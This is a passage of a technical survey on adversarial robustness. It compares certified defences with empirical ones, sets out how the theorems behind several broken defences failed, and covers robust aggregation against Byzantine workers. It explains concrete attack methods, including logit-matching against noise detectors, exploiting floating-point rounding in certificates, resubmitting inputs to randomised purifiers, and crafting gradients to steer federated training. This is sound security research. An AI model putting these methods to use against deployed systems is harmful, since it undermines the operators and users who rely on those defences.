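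On ImageNet the method certified 49% of images at a radius of 0.5 (with 67% clean accuracy), 37% at a radius of 1 (57%) and 12% at a radius of 3 (44%). A radius of 1 is enough to change one pixel value from black to white, or 1,000 values by about eight steps each. Larger radii need more noise, which destroys detail that the classifier needs. The base classifier must also train on noisy images, since ordinary training doesn't include them.

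### Bounds computed through the network

Other methods, such as interval bound propagation, examine the network itself. Interval bound propagation takes the range of values each pixel can have within the budget and computes the resulting range of every neuron, layer by layer. If the lowest possible score of the right class is above the highest possible score of every other class, no change within the budget can alter the classification. The computation takes little more than two ordinary passes, but the ranges are often too wide. For example, if a pixel lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and the network subtracts one copy of it from another, the true difference is always 0, but interval arithmetic treats the copies as independent and gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. Such errors add up over many layers.

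A convex relaxation keeps track of some of these connections. The kink in the ReLU function makes the exact problem hard. If a neuron's input z can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, its true output is the larger of z and 0. The relaxation allows any output between that value and the straight line (z + 1)/2. At z = 0, for example, the true output is 0, but the relaxation allows anything up to 0.5. The allowed outputs form a convex set, for which an optimiser can efficiently bound the worst case. The set includes every true output, so a guarantee over it also holds for the real network. But the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018) notes that the method may also reject harmless images.

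Designers of both kinds of method usually add the bound to the training loss so that the network learns to be easy to certify. This can leave the network too simple. For example, training drove many weights to exactly zero in the strongest such network that Cohen and colleagues compared with their own.

A third approach limits how fast the output can change. A network has Lipschitz constant K if its output changes by at most K times the distance that the input moves. A two-class network with output f(x) then keeps the same answer for any input within a distance of |f(x)|/K. Multiplying the constants of the layers gives a valid K for the network, but often a very loose one. Ten layers with a constant of 2 each give 1,024, even if the whole network is far less sensitive. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) avoids most of this looseness by building the network from orthogonal matrices, which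 rotate or reflect a list of numbers without changing its length. Each layer then has a constant of 1, and so does the network. The design was scaled to two billion parameters, whereas most earlier systems of this kind had at most 32 million.

### "Principled adversarial training"

The word "principled" is in the title of a method that tries to give adversarial training a proof. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, let the attacker change the whole distribution of images instead of giving each image its own budget. They measure the change by the Wasserstein distance, the lowest average cost of turning one distribution into another, where moving an image costs the square of the ℓ₂ distance. The designer minimises

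max over P with W(P, P₀) ≤ ρ of E_P[ L(θ, x, y) ]

where P₀ is the true distribution and ρ the attacker's budget. With ρ = 0.01, the attacker can move every image by 0.1, or move one image in a hundred by 1 and leave the rest alone.

This problem is too hard to solve directly for a deep network, so Sinha and colleagues replace the budget with a price, γ. For each image x₀ the attacker now looks for

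φ(θ, x₀) = max over x of [ L(θ, x, y) − γ‖x − x₀‖₂² ]

A large penalty on distance makes the attacker's search easy. Suppose that moving an image a distance t in some direction raises the loss by 3t + t². If the penalty is 3t², the attacker's net gain is 3t − 2t², which has a single peak at t = 0.75 that gradient ascent will find. If the penalty is 0.5t², the net gain is 3t + 0.5t², which keeps rising, and the search becomes as hard as in ordinary adversarial training. The argument requires a loss whose slope changes smoothly, so it covers networks with smooth activations but not those with ReLU.

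The certificate follows in one step. Whatever the attacker does, the average loss equals the average net gain plus γ times the average cost. The net gain on each image is at most φ and the average cost is at most ρ, so

worst average loss ≤ γρ + average of φ

For new images from the same source, the certificate also includes a term for sampling error, which Sinha and colleagues concede may be too large for practical use in security. Their plots of the certificate omit this term. They also give a version without it for a fixed set of test images.

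Both versions bound an average loss and give no guarantee for any single prediction. The certified changes are also small. Sinha and colleagues claim guarantees only for "small to moderate" robustness and say that for large budgets the method becomes a heuristic like the others. In their main test, on handwritten digits, the search had a single peak for 98% of training images. That share fell below 90% when they halved the penalty for changing an image. The method did worse than PGD training against large attacks. Training took five to ten times as long as ordinary training, about the same as other kinds of adversarial training, and clean accuracy stayed above 99%.

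The method did help outside the conditions it was built for. Sinha and colleagues also used it to train a program that balances a pole on a moving cart, in runs of up to 400 steps. When they doubled the pole's mass, an ordinarily trained program lasted 150 steps on average and the robust one lasted 334. Under much stronger gravity, the averages were 190 and 399. They gave no proof for these results and compared the method only with ordinary training.

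### Certified accuracy in 2026

The table compares recent certified results with the best RobustBench results, which are measured by running attacks. The fourth column shows the largest change, in steps out of 255, that can be made to every colour value at once and still be covered by the guarantee or test. Its ImageNet figures assume images of 224 × 224 pixels. HyCAS is a system from *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026), which reports clean accuracy of 85.4% on CIFAR-10 and 72.3% on ImageNet.

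| Data | System | Limit on changes | Equal change to every value | Accuracy within the limit | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | ℓ₂ 36/255 | 0.6 steps | 81.7% | proof |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | ℓ₂ 108/255 | 1.9 steps | 55.8% | proof |
| CIFAR-10 | HyCAS | ℓ₂ 0.75 | 3.5 steps | 44.3% | proof |
| CIFAR-10 | RobustBench record | ℓ∞ 8/255 | 8 steps | 75.28% | attacks |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt | ℓ₂ 36/255 | 0.1 steps | 41.2% | proof |
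| ImageNet | LipNeXt | ℓ₂ 1 | 0.7 steps | 22.4% | proof |
| ImageNet | HyCAS | ℓ₂ 1.5 | 1.0 steps | 32.7% | proof |
| ImageNet | RobustBench record | ℓ∞ 4/255 | 4 steps | 62.12% | attacks |

The proofs cover much smaller changes of this kind, and usually fewer images. The comparison is a little unfair, since an ℓ₂ certificate also covers large changes to a few values, which the ℓ∞ records do not. But it shows a large gap between the two kinds of evidence.

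Certificates for the ℓ∞ norm exist, though mainly for small networks. In 2020 the best released network trained with CROWN-IBP, a form of interval bound propagation, had a certified accuracy of about 29% on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 8/255. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) calls Lipschitz-based methods the undisputed leaders at that budget. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* still tests networks of only seven layers.

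Certified networks are also less accurate on clean images. The loss is now small on CIFAR-10, where Hu and colleagues' largest network, trained with the help of synthetic data, classifies 92.7% of clean images correctly. On ImageNet their networks reach 57.0% when trained for the small radius and 41.0% when trained for the large one. At a radius of 1 they certify fewer ImageNet images than Cohen and colleagues did in 2019, but they avoid that method's heavy sampling and its one-in-a-thousand chance of error. Smoothing can also be improved with more computation, for example by using a diffusion model, an image generator that also removes noise. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) found that such systems still did better than its own on ImageNet but were 9 to 12 times slower.

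### Rounding errors inside the certified radius

The proofs assume exact real numbers, but computers round them. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, showed that rounding can make the computed radius slightly larger than the true one, and that an attacker can find adversarial examples in the gap. Their attack moves the input straight towards the decision boundary by the computed radius, then tries many neighbouring floating-point numbers until one changes the model's prediction. PGD misses these examples because the two radii may differ only in the thirteenth decimal place.

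The attack succeeded on more than half of the inputs for random linear classifiers, where the formula for the radius is exact. It succeeded on up to 23% for a linear classifier of digits and up to 15% for a neural network certified by a leading verifier. These rates use ordinary floating-point arithmetic to decide whether an example is inside the radius. Under a stricter check they were lower, but still above zero. Jin and colleagues also showed that subtracting a small safety margin from the radius does not reliably fix the problem, because the error grows with the number of inputs and operations. In some cases they could still attack a radius reduced by 0.1.

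Randomised smoothing can give false certificates when it runs in floating-point arithmetic. A computer can add only a finite set of noise values, so a noisy image may still carry information about the exact pixel values it came from, and a base classifier can respond to that information. In *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, Voráček and Hein (2022) built an example with a certified radius of 1.26 and an adversarial example at a distance of 0.8, and they used the same weakness to produce false certificates on CIFAR-10.

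These failures came from the implementation, because the theorems hold for exact real numbers. Jin and colleagues fix this with interval arithmetic, rounding every lower limit down and every upper limit up so that the computed radius is never too large. Voráček and Hein give a sound version of smoothing for images with a fixed number of brightness levels, and it runs almost as fast as the original. Its certificates were very similar to the old ones for the ordinary classifiers they tested. Rounding errors therefore seem to do little harm to an honest user and to matter most when an untrusted party supplies the network.

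That case is harder to repair because different hardware may add the same numbers in a different order, which can change the result. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, 10¹⁶ + 1 − 10¹⁶ equals 0 when computed from left to right, but 10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶ + 1 equals 1. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that detect the order and precision of operations and change their behaviour in response. These networks fooled every verifier tested, and the weakness also affects interval arithmetic if the verifier does not account for how the deployed system computes. Verifying the actual program would address this, but *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports that software verifiers scale badly to large networks, so practitioners instead use models that assume infinite precision, or rely on testing.

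### Valid certificates for wrong answers

An attacker can also leave the certified region on purpose. In *Breaking certified defenses*, Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) looked for images that seem unchanged to people, get the wrong label and still receive a certificate. Their Shadow Attack penalises changes that look unnatural, such as sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, shifts in the average colour and unequal changes to red, green and blue, but it does not limit the ℓ₂ or ℓ∞ size of the change. It produces a large but smooth lightening or darkening of parts of the image.

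The attack on randomised smoothing averages its loss over 400 noisy copies of an image and pushes the vote towards a wrong class. A version limited to greyscale changes succeeded on 98.5% of the images on which the smoothed classifier did not abstain, and a less restricted version succeeded on all of them. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, the altered images had an average certified radius of 0.65, compared with 0.47 for natural images. The attack was weaker on ImageNet, where the average radius at σ = 1 was 0.64 for altered images and 1.04 for natural ones, although Ghiasi and colleagues tried only ten of the 999 wrong classes.

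They also attacked networks trained with CROWN-IBP on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The networks gave about a third of the altered images both a wrong label and a certificate, while they gave only about 28% of natural images the right label and a certificate. A user who trusted certified answers more than uncertified ones would have been worse off.

The theorem held and the implementation worked, as Ghiasi and colleagues acknowledge. Every image near the altered one does get the same wrong label. The fault was in the threat model, which equated changes that people would not notice with changes of small ℓ₂ or ℓ∞ size. Reading the certificate as a sign that nobody has tampered with the image makes the mistake worse. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) explains that certification cannot tell clean images from adversarial ones, since both can be certified. It also shows that certificates can help an attacker.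 The nearest adversarial example must lie outside the certified radius, so the search can skip everything closer. An attack built on this idea found the smallest adversarial example 74% more often than comparable attacks.

One repair is to certify the changes that an attacker would really make. *CertMask* (2025), for example, certifies image classifiers against a square sticker that covers up to 3% of an ImageNet picture, whatever is printed on the sticker. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes forms of smoothing that certify regions of other shapes, which allow larger changes in some directions than in others. Each of these methods covers only the changes it describes, and nobody has a mathematical description of every change that people would fail to notice. The other repair is to claim less for certificates. Cullen, Montague and colleagues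 (2025), in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, warn that the word "guaranteed" creates expectations that certificates do not meet, and that practitioners have no clear criteria for judging certification schemes.

### Limits set by dimension

The worked example certified a radius of 1.16, but covering an ℓ∞ attack at 8/255 required 1.74. On CIFAR-10, raising the noise to σ = 0.75 would close that gap if the base classifier still labelled 99% of the noisy copies correctly. A 224 × 224 ImageNet image has 150,528 values, so the same attack can have an ℓ2 length of about 12.2. Certifying against it with the same 99% would take σ = 5.2, more than five times the range from black to white, and no classifier could recognise an image through that much noise.

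Changing the noise distribution does not avoid the need for more noise as images get larger. Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, proved that any noise distribution that certifies an ℓ∞ radius ε for every base classifier must have a variance at least proportional to dε² in 99% of the pixels, where d is the number of input values. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) gives a similar limit for any method that uses only the probability of a correct answer under noise, and finds that Gaussian noise is within a constant factor of the best possible.

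Cohen and colleagues' partial answer was that larger images tolerate more noise, because averaging neighbouring pixels cancels much of it. Averaging blocks of 4 × 4 pixels cuts the noise to a quarter, so an image of 224 × 224 pixels can tolerate about four times as much noise as the same image at 56 × 56. Its ℓ₂ radius can then be four times as large, which matches the increase in the ℓ₂ length of an ℓ∞ attack. This works only if the classifier can manage with the coarse image, because the noise destroys the finer detail.

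*Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) extends the concern about high dimensions to the ℓ₂ norm, citing an upper bound on the radius that contains a factor of 1/√d. But for Gaussian noise the bound stays at about 5σ in any dimension, because it multiplies that factor by the typical length of the noise, which grows as √d.

Gaussian smoothing is poorly suited to the ℓ∞ threat model, even though the theorem and the code are both correct. It naturally certifies a ball in the ℓ₂ norm, and in high dimensions only a tiny ℓ∞ budget fits inside that ball. The impossibility results assume that the defender knows nothing about the base classifier except its vote, so a method that uses more information could avoid the limit. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) describes two attempts to do this. One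 reduces the dimension of the images before smoothing, on the theory that natural images occupy only a small part of pixel space. The other, double sampling, also measures how the base classifier votes under a second kind of noise. Bound propagation avoids the limit because it uses the network's weights, but its ranges become too loose on the large networks that smoothing was meant to handle.

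## Defences motivated by theory but not bounded by it

The proof behind randomised smoothing applies to a single image and every allowed change to it. The mathematics behind many other defences is about something else, such as how densely a network packs its training images or how closely two distributions match. The best evidence on such defences comes from a 2020 study in which Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen defences they examined. By their count, the share of defence papers that included an adaptive attack rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020, so neglect of adaptive attacks does not explain the result.

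The new attacks used only well-known tools. Designers had often borrowed an adaptive attack from an earlier paper without working out how to aim it at their own defence. Tramèr and colleagues sent their results to the designers of all thirteen defences, and twelve replied and confirmed them. Four of the defences came with a theoretical argument detailed enough to show where it failed to establish robustness.

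### A statistical test for noise-sensitive logits

Random noise tends to undo part of an attack. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, built a detector on this observation. Suppose the classifier assigns image x to class y. For every other class i, the detector computes how much of y's lead over i disappears when it adds noise η:

Dᵢ(x) = [ Z(x)_y − Z(x)ᵢ ] − E[ Z(x + η)_y − Z(x + η)ᵢ ]

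Z again stands for the logits. The detector standardises the values of D and raises an alarm if any exceeds its threshold. On CIFAR-10 it caught 99.1% of PGD attacks and flagged only 0.2% of clean images. Roth and colleagues also tested it against an attacker who knew about the noise and averaged the loss over 100 noisy copies. The detector still caught 71.4% of those attacks, with a false alarm rate of 4.5%.

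The theory consists of three short propositions about the network's last hidden layer, whose features determine the logits through a weighted sum. If an attacker could change the features directly, the most efficient way to turn class y into class z would be to move them along w_z − w_y, the difference between the two classes' weights. Any successful change must point at least partly in that direction, and a small enough gradient step on the pixels moves the features closer to the attacker's target. These propositions are true, but they don't show that an adversarial image must be sensitive to noise, as the detector requires. Roth and colleagues state this sensitivity as a conjecture about "common adversarial attacks" and support it with experiments on attacks that already existed.

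The propositions describe an attacker's best move against a classifier that has no detector. As an invented example, suppose a typical clean image has a lead of 10, which noise reduces to 9, so D is 1. PGD tries to maximise confidence and might produce a lead of 40 that falls to 15 under noise, giving a D of 25. The Carlini–Wagner attack looks for the smallest change that crosses the class boundary, so its image might have a lead of 0.1 that becomes a deficit of 5, giving a D of 5.1. The detector can flag both. An adversarial image with a lead of 10 that falls to 9 would pass, and the theory does not rule it out.

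Tramèr and colleagues looked for such images directly. They took a clean image x_t from another class and searched for an altered image x′ that minimised

‖Z(x′) − Z(x_t)‖₂²

so that the attacked image had the logits of an ordinary one. This fooled the classifier every time, and the detector caught only 17% of the images. A slower version of the detector, which uses ten sources of noise, caught 10%. When the attack also averaged this objective over noise, the detector caught none, all within the original budget of 8/255. Roth and colleagues had averaged over noise too, but their objective still rewarded an excessive lead. Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran independently published a very similar attack in *Are Odds Really Odd?* (2019), after first strengthening the detector with a trained classifier.

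Another of the thirteen defences also checks for excessive confidence. It measures sensitivity to noise and counts the attack steps needed to change the classifier's answer, since an image classified with excessive confidence needs unusually many. Tramèr and colleagues started from a high-confidence adversarial image and searched along the line back to the original until they found a point that passed both checks. On CIFAR-10, this attack reduced accuracy to 0%, and the defence detected none of the adversarial images.

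The test of Roth and colleagues might be more useful on an adversarially trained network, because matching another image's logits is hard there. Tramèr and colleagues left open whether this is so.

### A recovery theorem for damaged images

Bafna, Murtagh and Vyas (2018), in *Thwarting Adversarial Examples*, came much closer to a real guarantee. Their attacker may change up to t pixels by any amount, which researchers call an ℓ₀ budget. Their defence uses the fact behind JPEG compression that a small number of wave patterns, k, captures most of a natural image. The algorithm repeats two steps:

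1. Subtract the current estimate of the damage from the received image, and keep the k strongest wave patterns of what is left.
2. Subtract the current estimate of the compressed image from the received image, and keep the t largest differences as the new estimate of the damage.

A classifier trained on compressed images then labels the result. According to the main theorem, the distance between the recovered image and the compressed original is at most a constant times

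√(kt/n) · ‖r‖₂

where n is the number of pixels and r is the part of the original that compression discards. The bound holds whichever t pixels the attacker picks and however much they change, so it does cover the worst attack.

The theoretical guarantee behind Bafna and colleagues' defence bounds a distance between images, but robustness is about labels. To prove robustness, they would also need to show that the classifier gives the same label to every image within that distance, and adversarial examples are the images for which it does not. They acknowledged that a small number of adversarial examples might remain near the original image, but thought it unclear how an attacker would find them because the defence was not differentiable. They also suggested starting the algorithm from random values to make it unpredictable, but did not do so in their experiments.

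The theorem is also weaker in practice than its general form suggests. The proof relies on an inequality that limits how much a few wave patterns can resemble a few changed pixels. Even for the most favourable transform, it amounts to

3√(kt/n) ≤ 0.19

For the handwritten digits, n is 784 and k is 40, so a single changed pixel makes the left side 0.68. The proof therefore does not cover even one changed pixel at these settings. The algorithm still worked against existing attacks well beyond what the proof covers. After the few-pixel attack from the distillation experiments had changed 55 pixels, the classifier labelled 77.7% of the recovered digits correctly.

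Tramèr and colleagues doubted that figure from the start, because earlier research had found that changing 25 pixels is enough to make people read a digit differently. Every step of the defence was also differentiable, so they could run the ℓ₀ version of the Carlini–Wagner attack unmodified on the whole system. The attack needed to change a median of 14.8 pixels, compared with a published figure of 15 for a network with no defence.

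### Dense features and the Max-Mahalanobis loss

Some theorems do not concern attacked images at all. Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness*, started from earlier work showing that robust classifiers can need far more training data than ordinary ones. Instead of collecting more data, they tried to pack the existing data more densely in the network's feature space. Their Max-Mahalanobis centre loss assigns each class y a fixed centre μ_y, places the centres as far apart as possible, and trains the network to minimise

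½‖z − μ_y‖₂²

where z is the list of features the network computes for an image. The classifier then picks the class with the nearest centre.

Their main theorem describes the density of training images around a feature point with loss C. It is proportional to

N · p(C) / C^((d−1)/2)

where N is the number of training images in the class, p(C) is the relative frequency of losses near C, and d is the number of features. With 11 features, halving the loss multiplies the density by 32 if p(C) stays the same. A companion theorem shows that the usual softmax loss can push features further apart as it falls.

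The density counts only training images, not an attacker's images. In the ten-class network the centres are about 14.9 apart, so an attacker has to move an image's features a little over 7 units towards another centre to change the answer. Whether a pixel change of 8/255 can do this depends on how much it changes the features, which neither theorem limits. Pang and colleagues link density to robustness only "intuitively", arguing that a point in a dense region has enough neighbours for the network to learn from.

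The method required little extra computation and barely affected clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10 the network classified 92.7% of clean images correctly. Under the strongest PGD attack at 8/255, its accuracy was 24.8%, compared with 3.6% for ordinary training. Pang and colleagues also ran an attack that estimates gradients from queries, as further evidence against gradient masking. Accuracy under this attack fell from 57% to 41% and then 37% as they increased the number of samples per estimate. They took this as convergence towards the PGD result, although accuracy was still falling when they stopped.

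Tramèr and colleagues noticed that the largest logit was usually near 0 and the others near −200, which reminded them of defensive distillation. Dividing the logits by a constant reduced accuracy from 24% to 18%. They then ignored the softmax and minimised the distance from the features to each wrong class's centre in turn, which reduced accuracy to below 0.5%.

Tramèr and colleagues write that the original paper contains no analysis of adaptive attacks, but Pang and colleagues include a section on them and describe attacks that use the centre loss itself. Their targeted attack is almost the same as the one that broke the defence. The clearest difference is that Tramèr and colleagues tried all nine wrong classes for each image, which could explain much of the gap between the results. The original attack on a single target left 26.6% accuracy, and if nine such attempts failed independently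 at that rate, hardly any image would survive them all. Real failures are correlated, so this is only a rough argument, but it shows how an evaluation can use the right loss and still greatly overestimate robustness.

### Generative classifiers and the accuracy of the model

An ordinary classifier learns the probability of each class given an image. A generative classifier learns how probable an image x is within each class y and applies Bayes' rule:

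p(y | x) = p(x | y) p(y) / p(x)

A generative classifier has a natural way to reject strange inputs, since an image that is improbable under every class probably belongs to none of them. Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2018) argued in *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?* that such a model is robust if it closely matches the true distribution. It then accepts an image as a dog only when the image lies close to real pictures of dogs, so the label must be right unless the image is ambiguous.

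The argument is sensible, but it depends on the model being accurate on the images an attacker would choose. Training rewards a model for giving real images a high probability on average, but it gives much less control over the probabilities of odd images that no camera would produce. Li and colleagues acknowledged that existing generative models fail to recognise some outliers.

The fully generative classifiers they tried also got fewer than half of the clean images in CIFAR-10, a set of natural images, right, so the main tests used handwritten digits and a simpler set of aeroplanes and frogs. For the full CIFAR-10 task, they gave the generative classifier features from an ordinary network. That improved accuracy but weakened the argument, because the model now measured whether the features looked normal, and an attacker can alter an image until its features do.

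In the main gradient-based tests, the attacker could differentiate through the classifier but did not know that a detector existed. Some attacks still failed to reduce accuracy to zero with very large perturbation budgets, including a budget of 0.5 on digits. This failure suggests gradient masking.

Tramèr and colleagues attacked the version that Li and colleagues had found most robust. It draws random hidden descriptions of an image and gives each class a score that combines four terms. Some measure how probable the description is and how well it reproduces the image, and one measures how well it predicts the class. Only this last term, which is much like an ordinary classifier's output, varied enough between classes to affect the prediction. Attacking it alone reduced accuracy to below 5% on both digits and CIFAR-10, and the detector caught only 20% and 10% of the attacks, respectively.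 On CIFAR-10, an attack that copied the ordinary network's features from a clean image of another class fooled both the classifier and the detector every time.

On digits, the attack on each image succeeded about 90% of the time. It failed the rest of the time because of the defence's randomness, which also caused the classifier to mislabel clean digits 5% to 10% of the time. An attacker could therefore resubmit an unaltered image until the classifier got it wrong. When Tramèr and colleagues fixed the random draws, which did not change the classifier's accuracy, the attack succeeded on every image.

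### Purification with diffusion models

Diffusion models revived the idea, used earlier in PixelDefend and Defense-GAN, of cleaning an image before classifying it. A diffusion model is trained on images with increasing amounts of noise and learns to remove the noise step by step. DiffPure, which Weili Nie and others proposed in 2022, adds a moderate amount of noise to a suspect image, which should mask the attacker's small changes. It then runs the denoising process to recover a natural image for an ordinary classifier.

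The supporting theorem shows that the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how different two distributions are) between clean and attacked images keeps falling as noise increases. With enough noise the two distributions become almost the same, but that much noise also destroys the content of the images.

For a single image and its attacked version, a simple formula shows how much separation remains at moderate noise. If the attacker changes the image by δ and the noise has standard deviation σ, the divergence between the two clouds of noisy copies is

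‖δ‖₂² / (2σ²)

This leaves out the slight shrinking that diffusion models also apply to the image. An attack at 8/255 can move a CIFAR-10 image by 1.74, so the divergence is about 24 at σ = 0.25 and about 6 at σ = 0.5. The divergence falls as the noise increases, as the theorem requires, but at σ = 0.5 the centres of the clouds are still 3.5 standard deviations apart, so much of what the attacker added survives the noise.

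Even a perfect match between distributions would not protect individual images, because the theorem does not account for labels. Suppose a collection has equal numbers of 3s and 7s, and an attacker could turn every 3 into a natural-looking 7 and every 7 into a natural-looking 3. The distribution of images would not change, so the divergence would be zero, yet every label would be wrong. Small pixel changes cannot do this alone, but if they move a 3 far enough for the denoiser to restore it as a 7, the classifier receives a clean 7. Randomised smoothing also adds noise, but its theorem bounds the vote for each image separately.

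A second theorem in the DiffPure paper bounds the distance between the purified image and the clean original. The bound is the size of the attacker's change plus two terms for the noise and the denoising, so it is larger than the change itself. As with the Fourier defence, a bound on distance doesn't guarantee that the label stays the same unless the classifier is guaranteed to give the same label to every image within that distance of the original.

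DiffPure's designers reported about 71% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, higher than the best adversarially trained networks of the time. Attacking it properly takes a lot of computation, because the gradient has to pass through many denoising steps and the result changes with every draw of noise. In 2023 Minjong Lee and Dongwoo Kim computed gradients through a shortened version of the denoising process, averaged them over the noise and measured about 47% for the same kind of network. That was still slightly higher than the robust accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' original CIFAR-10 network.

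In a later paper on an attack toolkit called DiffBreak, Kassis and others attributed the remaining robustness to incorrect gradients and to tests that purified each attacked image only once. Talluri reports that the defence collapsed when they corrected both faults, even in a version that takes a majority vote over several purified copies. According to Talluri, a separate evaluation called DiffHammer confirmed this. The evidence covers only images, as nobody in the survey had tested purification of sound or text in the same way. None of the survey's nine main sources defends purification against these results, though nine is a small sample.

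The result of a robustness test depends heavily on the number of purifications. Suppose an attacked image fools the classifier on 10% of noise draws. A test with one draw would count it as robust nine times out of ten, but an attacker who can submit it 50 times has a 99.5% chance of succeeding at least once. Talluri recommends testing at least 50 draws. A majority vote over several draws is a reasonable defence against repeated submissions, since one unlucky draw no longer decides the outcome, but the attacker can then look for changes that fool most draws.

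### When mathematics lends authority

In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018), Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt criticised papers that use mathematics to impress rather than to clarify, a habit they called "mathiness", a term borrowed from the economist Paul Romer. They objected, among other things, to theorems that lend authority to experimental results without supporting a paper's main claim. Their examples included some of Steinhardt's own earlier work, so they did not regard the habit as a sign of bad faith.

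The criticism fits the Max-Mahalanobis loss best. Tramèr and colleagues remarked that most of its theory was unrelated to the defence itself, and they broke the defence without using any of that theory. The criticism is less fair to the others. Bafna and colleagues proved a difficult and relevant result and stated its limits, Roth and colleagues labelled their conjecture as a conjecture, and Li and colleagues stated the assumption that their argument needed. A reader of any of these papers could find the gap between the theory and the defence, but a proof a few pages before a table of high accuracies makes the accuracies look better supported than they are.

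A defence that has been broken may still rest on a useful idea, and Tramèr and colleagues found some evidence of this in ME-Net, one of the thirteen defences they attacked. ME-Net hides random pixels and reconstructs the image before classifying it. Their attacks reduced its accuracy from 35% to 15%, but they could not get its underlying classifier below 10% with perturbations of 8/255, even after removing the reconstruction step. An ordinarily trained network would have had almost no accuracy left. Training on damaged and repaired images had apparently made the network more robust, though by much less than the published figures suggested.

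Theory can be useful even when it provides no guarantee. It may suggest a method nobody would have tried, or explain why an attack works. The feature-space analysis in *The Odds are Odd* explains why standard attacks produce such distinctive logits, but it does not show that all successful attacks must produce them.

### A question to ask of any theorem

A reader can check most of these defences without following the proofs by asking whether the theorem's conclusion covers the strongest possible attack on the complete system, including any detector, and whether it applies to the system's final answer.

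Another of the thirteen defences is based on error-correcting codes. It gives each class a string of 0s and 1s, trains a separate network to predict each position, and picks the class whose string is closest to the predictions. If any two strings differ in at least 7 positions, coding theory guarantees that the right class wins despite up to 3 wrong predictions. This worst-case guarantee does not limit how many wrong predictions an attacker can cause with a small change to the image. Tramèr and colleagues reduced the defence's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 57% to under 5%.

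A training objective can also leave out something an attacker can do. Asymmetrical adversarial training gives each class its own detector and trains it to score images from other classes low, even under the worst allowed change to the image. Tramèr and colleagues initially expected this defence to hold up because its design was simple and its original evaluation was careful. But the training uses only clean images when it teaches a detector to score its own class high, so it doesn't account for an attacker who lowers that score. When the detectors were also used as the classifier, a better attack reduced robust accuracy from 55% to 37%. This is lower than ordinary adversarial training achieves, but far higher than most of the other defences retained.

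A defence can fail this check and still be robust, since no theorem bounds an attacker's success against a large adversarially trained network either.

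## Robust averaging against poisoned data and false gradients

The attacks discussed so far alter the inputs to a trained model. An attacker can also interfere with training by adding false examples to the data or sending false results from computers that share the work. Statisticians have long studied the similar problem of estimating an average when some of the numbers are wrong, so their theory applies more directly here than to altered images. The first defences based on it still failed within two years, because their guarantees depended on correct results varying little, and in large models those results vary a great deal.

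### How one worker can control an average

Large models often train on many machines at once. In each round, a server sends the current parameters to n workers, each worker computes a gradient from its own data, and the server averages the gradients and updates the model. In federated learning, the workers may be phones or hospitals that keep their data private, so the server cannot check their results. Researchers call a worker Byzantine if it may send anything, whether through malice or a fault.

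Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that a single Byzantine worker can set the average to any value. If nine workers send 1 for some coordinate of the gradient, a tenth can make the average −5 by sending −59. The same attack works against any fixed weighted average that gives every worker some weight.

The median resists this attack because it stays within the range of the honest values as long as most workers are honest, however extreme the other values are. The trimmed mean discards the β largest and β smallest values and averages the rest, which gives the same protection if β is at least the number of bad workers. The server applies either rule to each coordinate separately.

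Staying within the honest range is a weak guarantee, as an example from *Fall of Empires* (2019) shows. Three honest workers send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, with a mean of 0.1, and two bad workers send −4 and −2. The median is −0.1, an honest value with the wrong sign, so the model moves the wrong way.

### Krum's rule and its theorem

Blanchard and colleagues' rule, Krum, treats each gradient as a single vector and selects one of them. Selecting the vector closest to all the others would not be safe, because bad workers can collude. Some send very distant vectors, which drag the overall average away from the honest ones, and another sends that average, which is then the closest to everyone. Krum therefore ignores distant vectors. If at most f of the n workers are bad, it gives each vector Vᵢ the score

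s(i) = Σ ‖Vᵢ − Vⱼ‖², summed over the n − f − 2 vectors closest to Vᵢ

and selects the vector with the lowest score.

The theorem assumes attackers who know the whole system, including every honest gradient. It guarantees that the selected vector points, on average, in roughly the direction of the true gradient g, provided that 2f + 2 < n and

η(n, f) · √d · σ < ‖g‖

Here d is the number of parameters, σ is the standard deviation of each coordinate of an honest gradient, and η is a factor that depends on n and f. The theorem covers the worst attacker, unlike several of the theorems behind the image defences, but its condition is hard to meet. With 51 workers, ten of them bad, η is about 19.6. If the true gradient is spread evenly over the coordinates, each coordinate must be almost 20 times as large as σ. Computing each gradient from more examples reduces σ, but the true gradient shrinks towards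 zero as training converges, so the condition eventually fails.

### A small shift in a million coordinates

Suppose a model has a million parameters and each coordinate of an honest gradient has standard deviation σ = 0.01. An honest gradient then typically lies √1,000,000 × 0.01 = 10 from the mean, and about 14 from any other honest gradient. An attacker can take the mean and add 0.01 to every coordinate. Each coordinate is then only one standard deviation from the mean, which looks normal, but the whole vector has moved by 10 in a direction the attacker chose.

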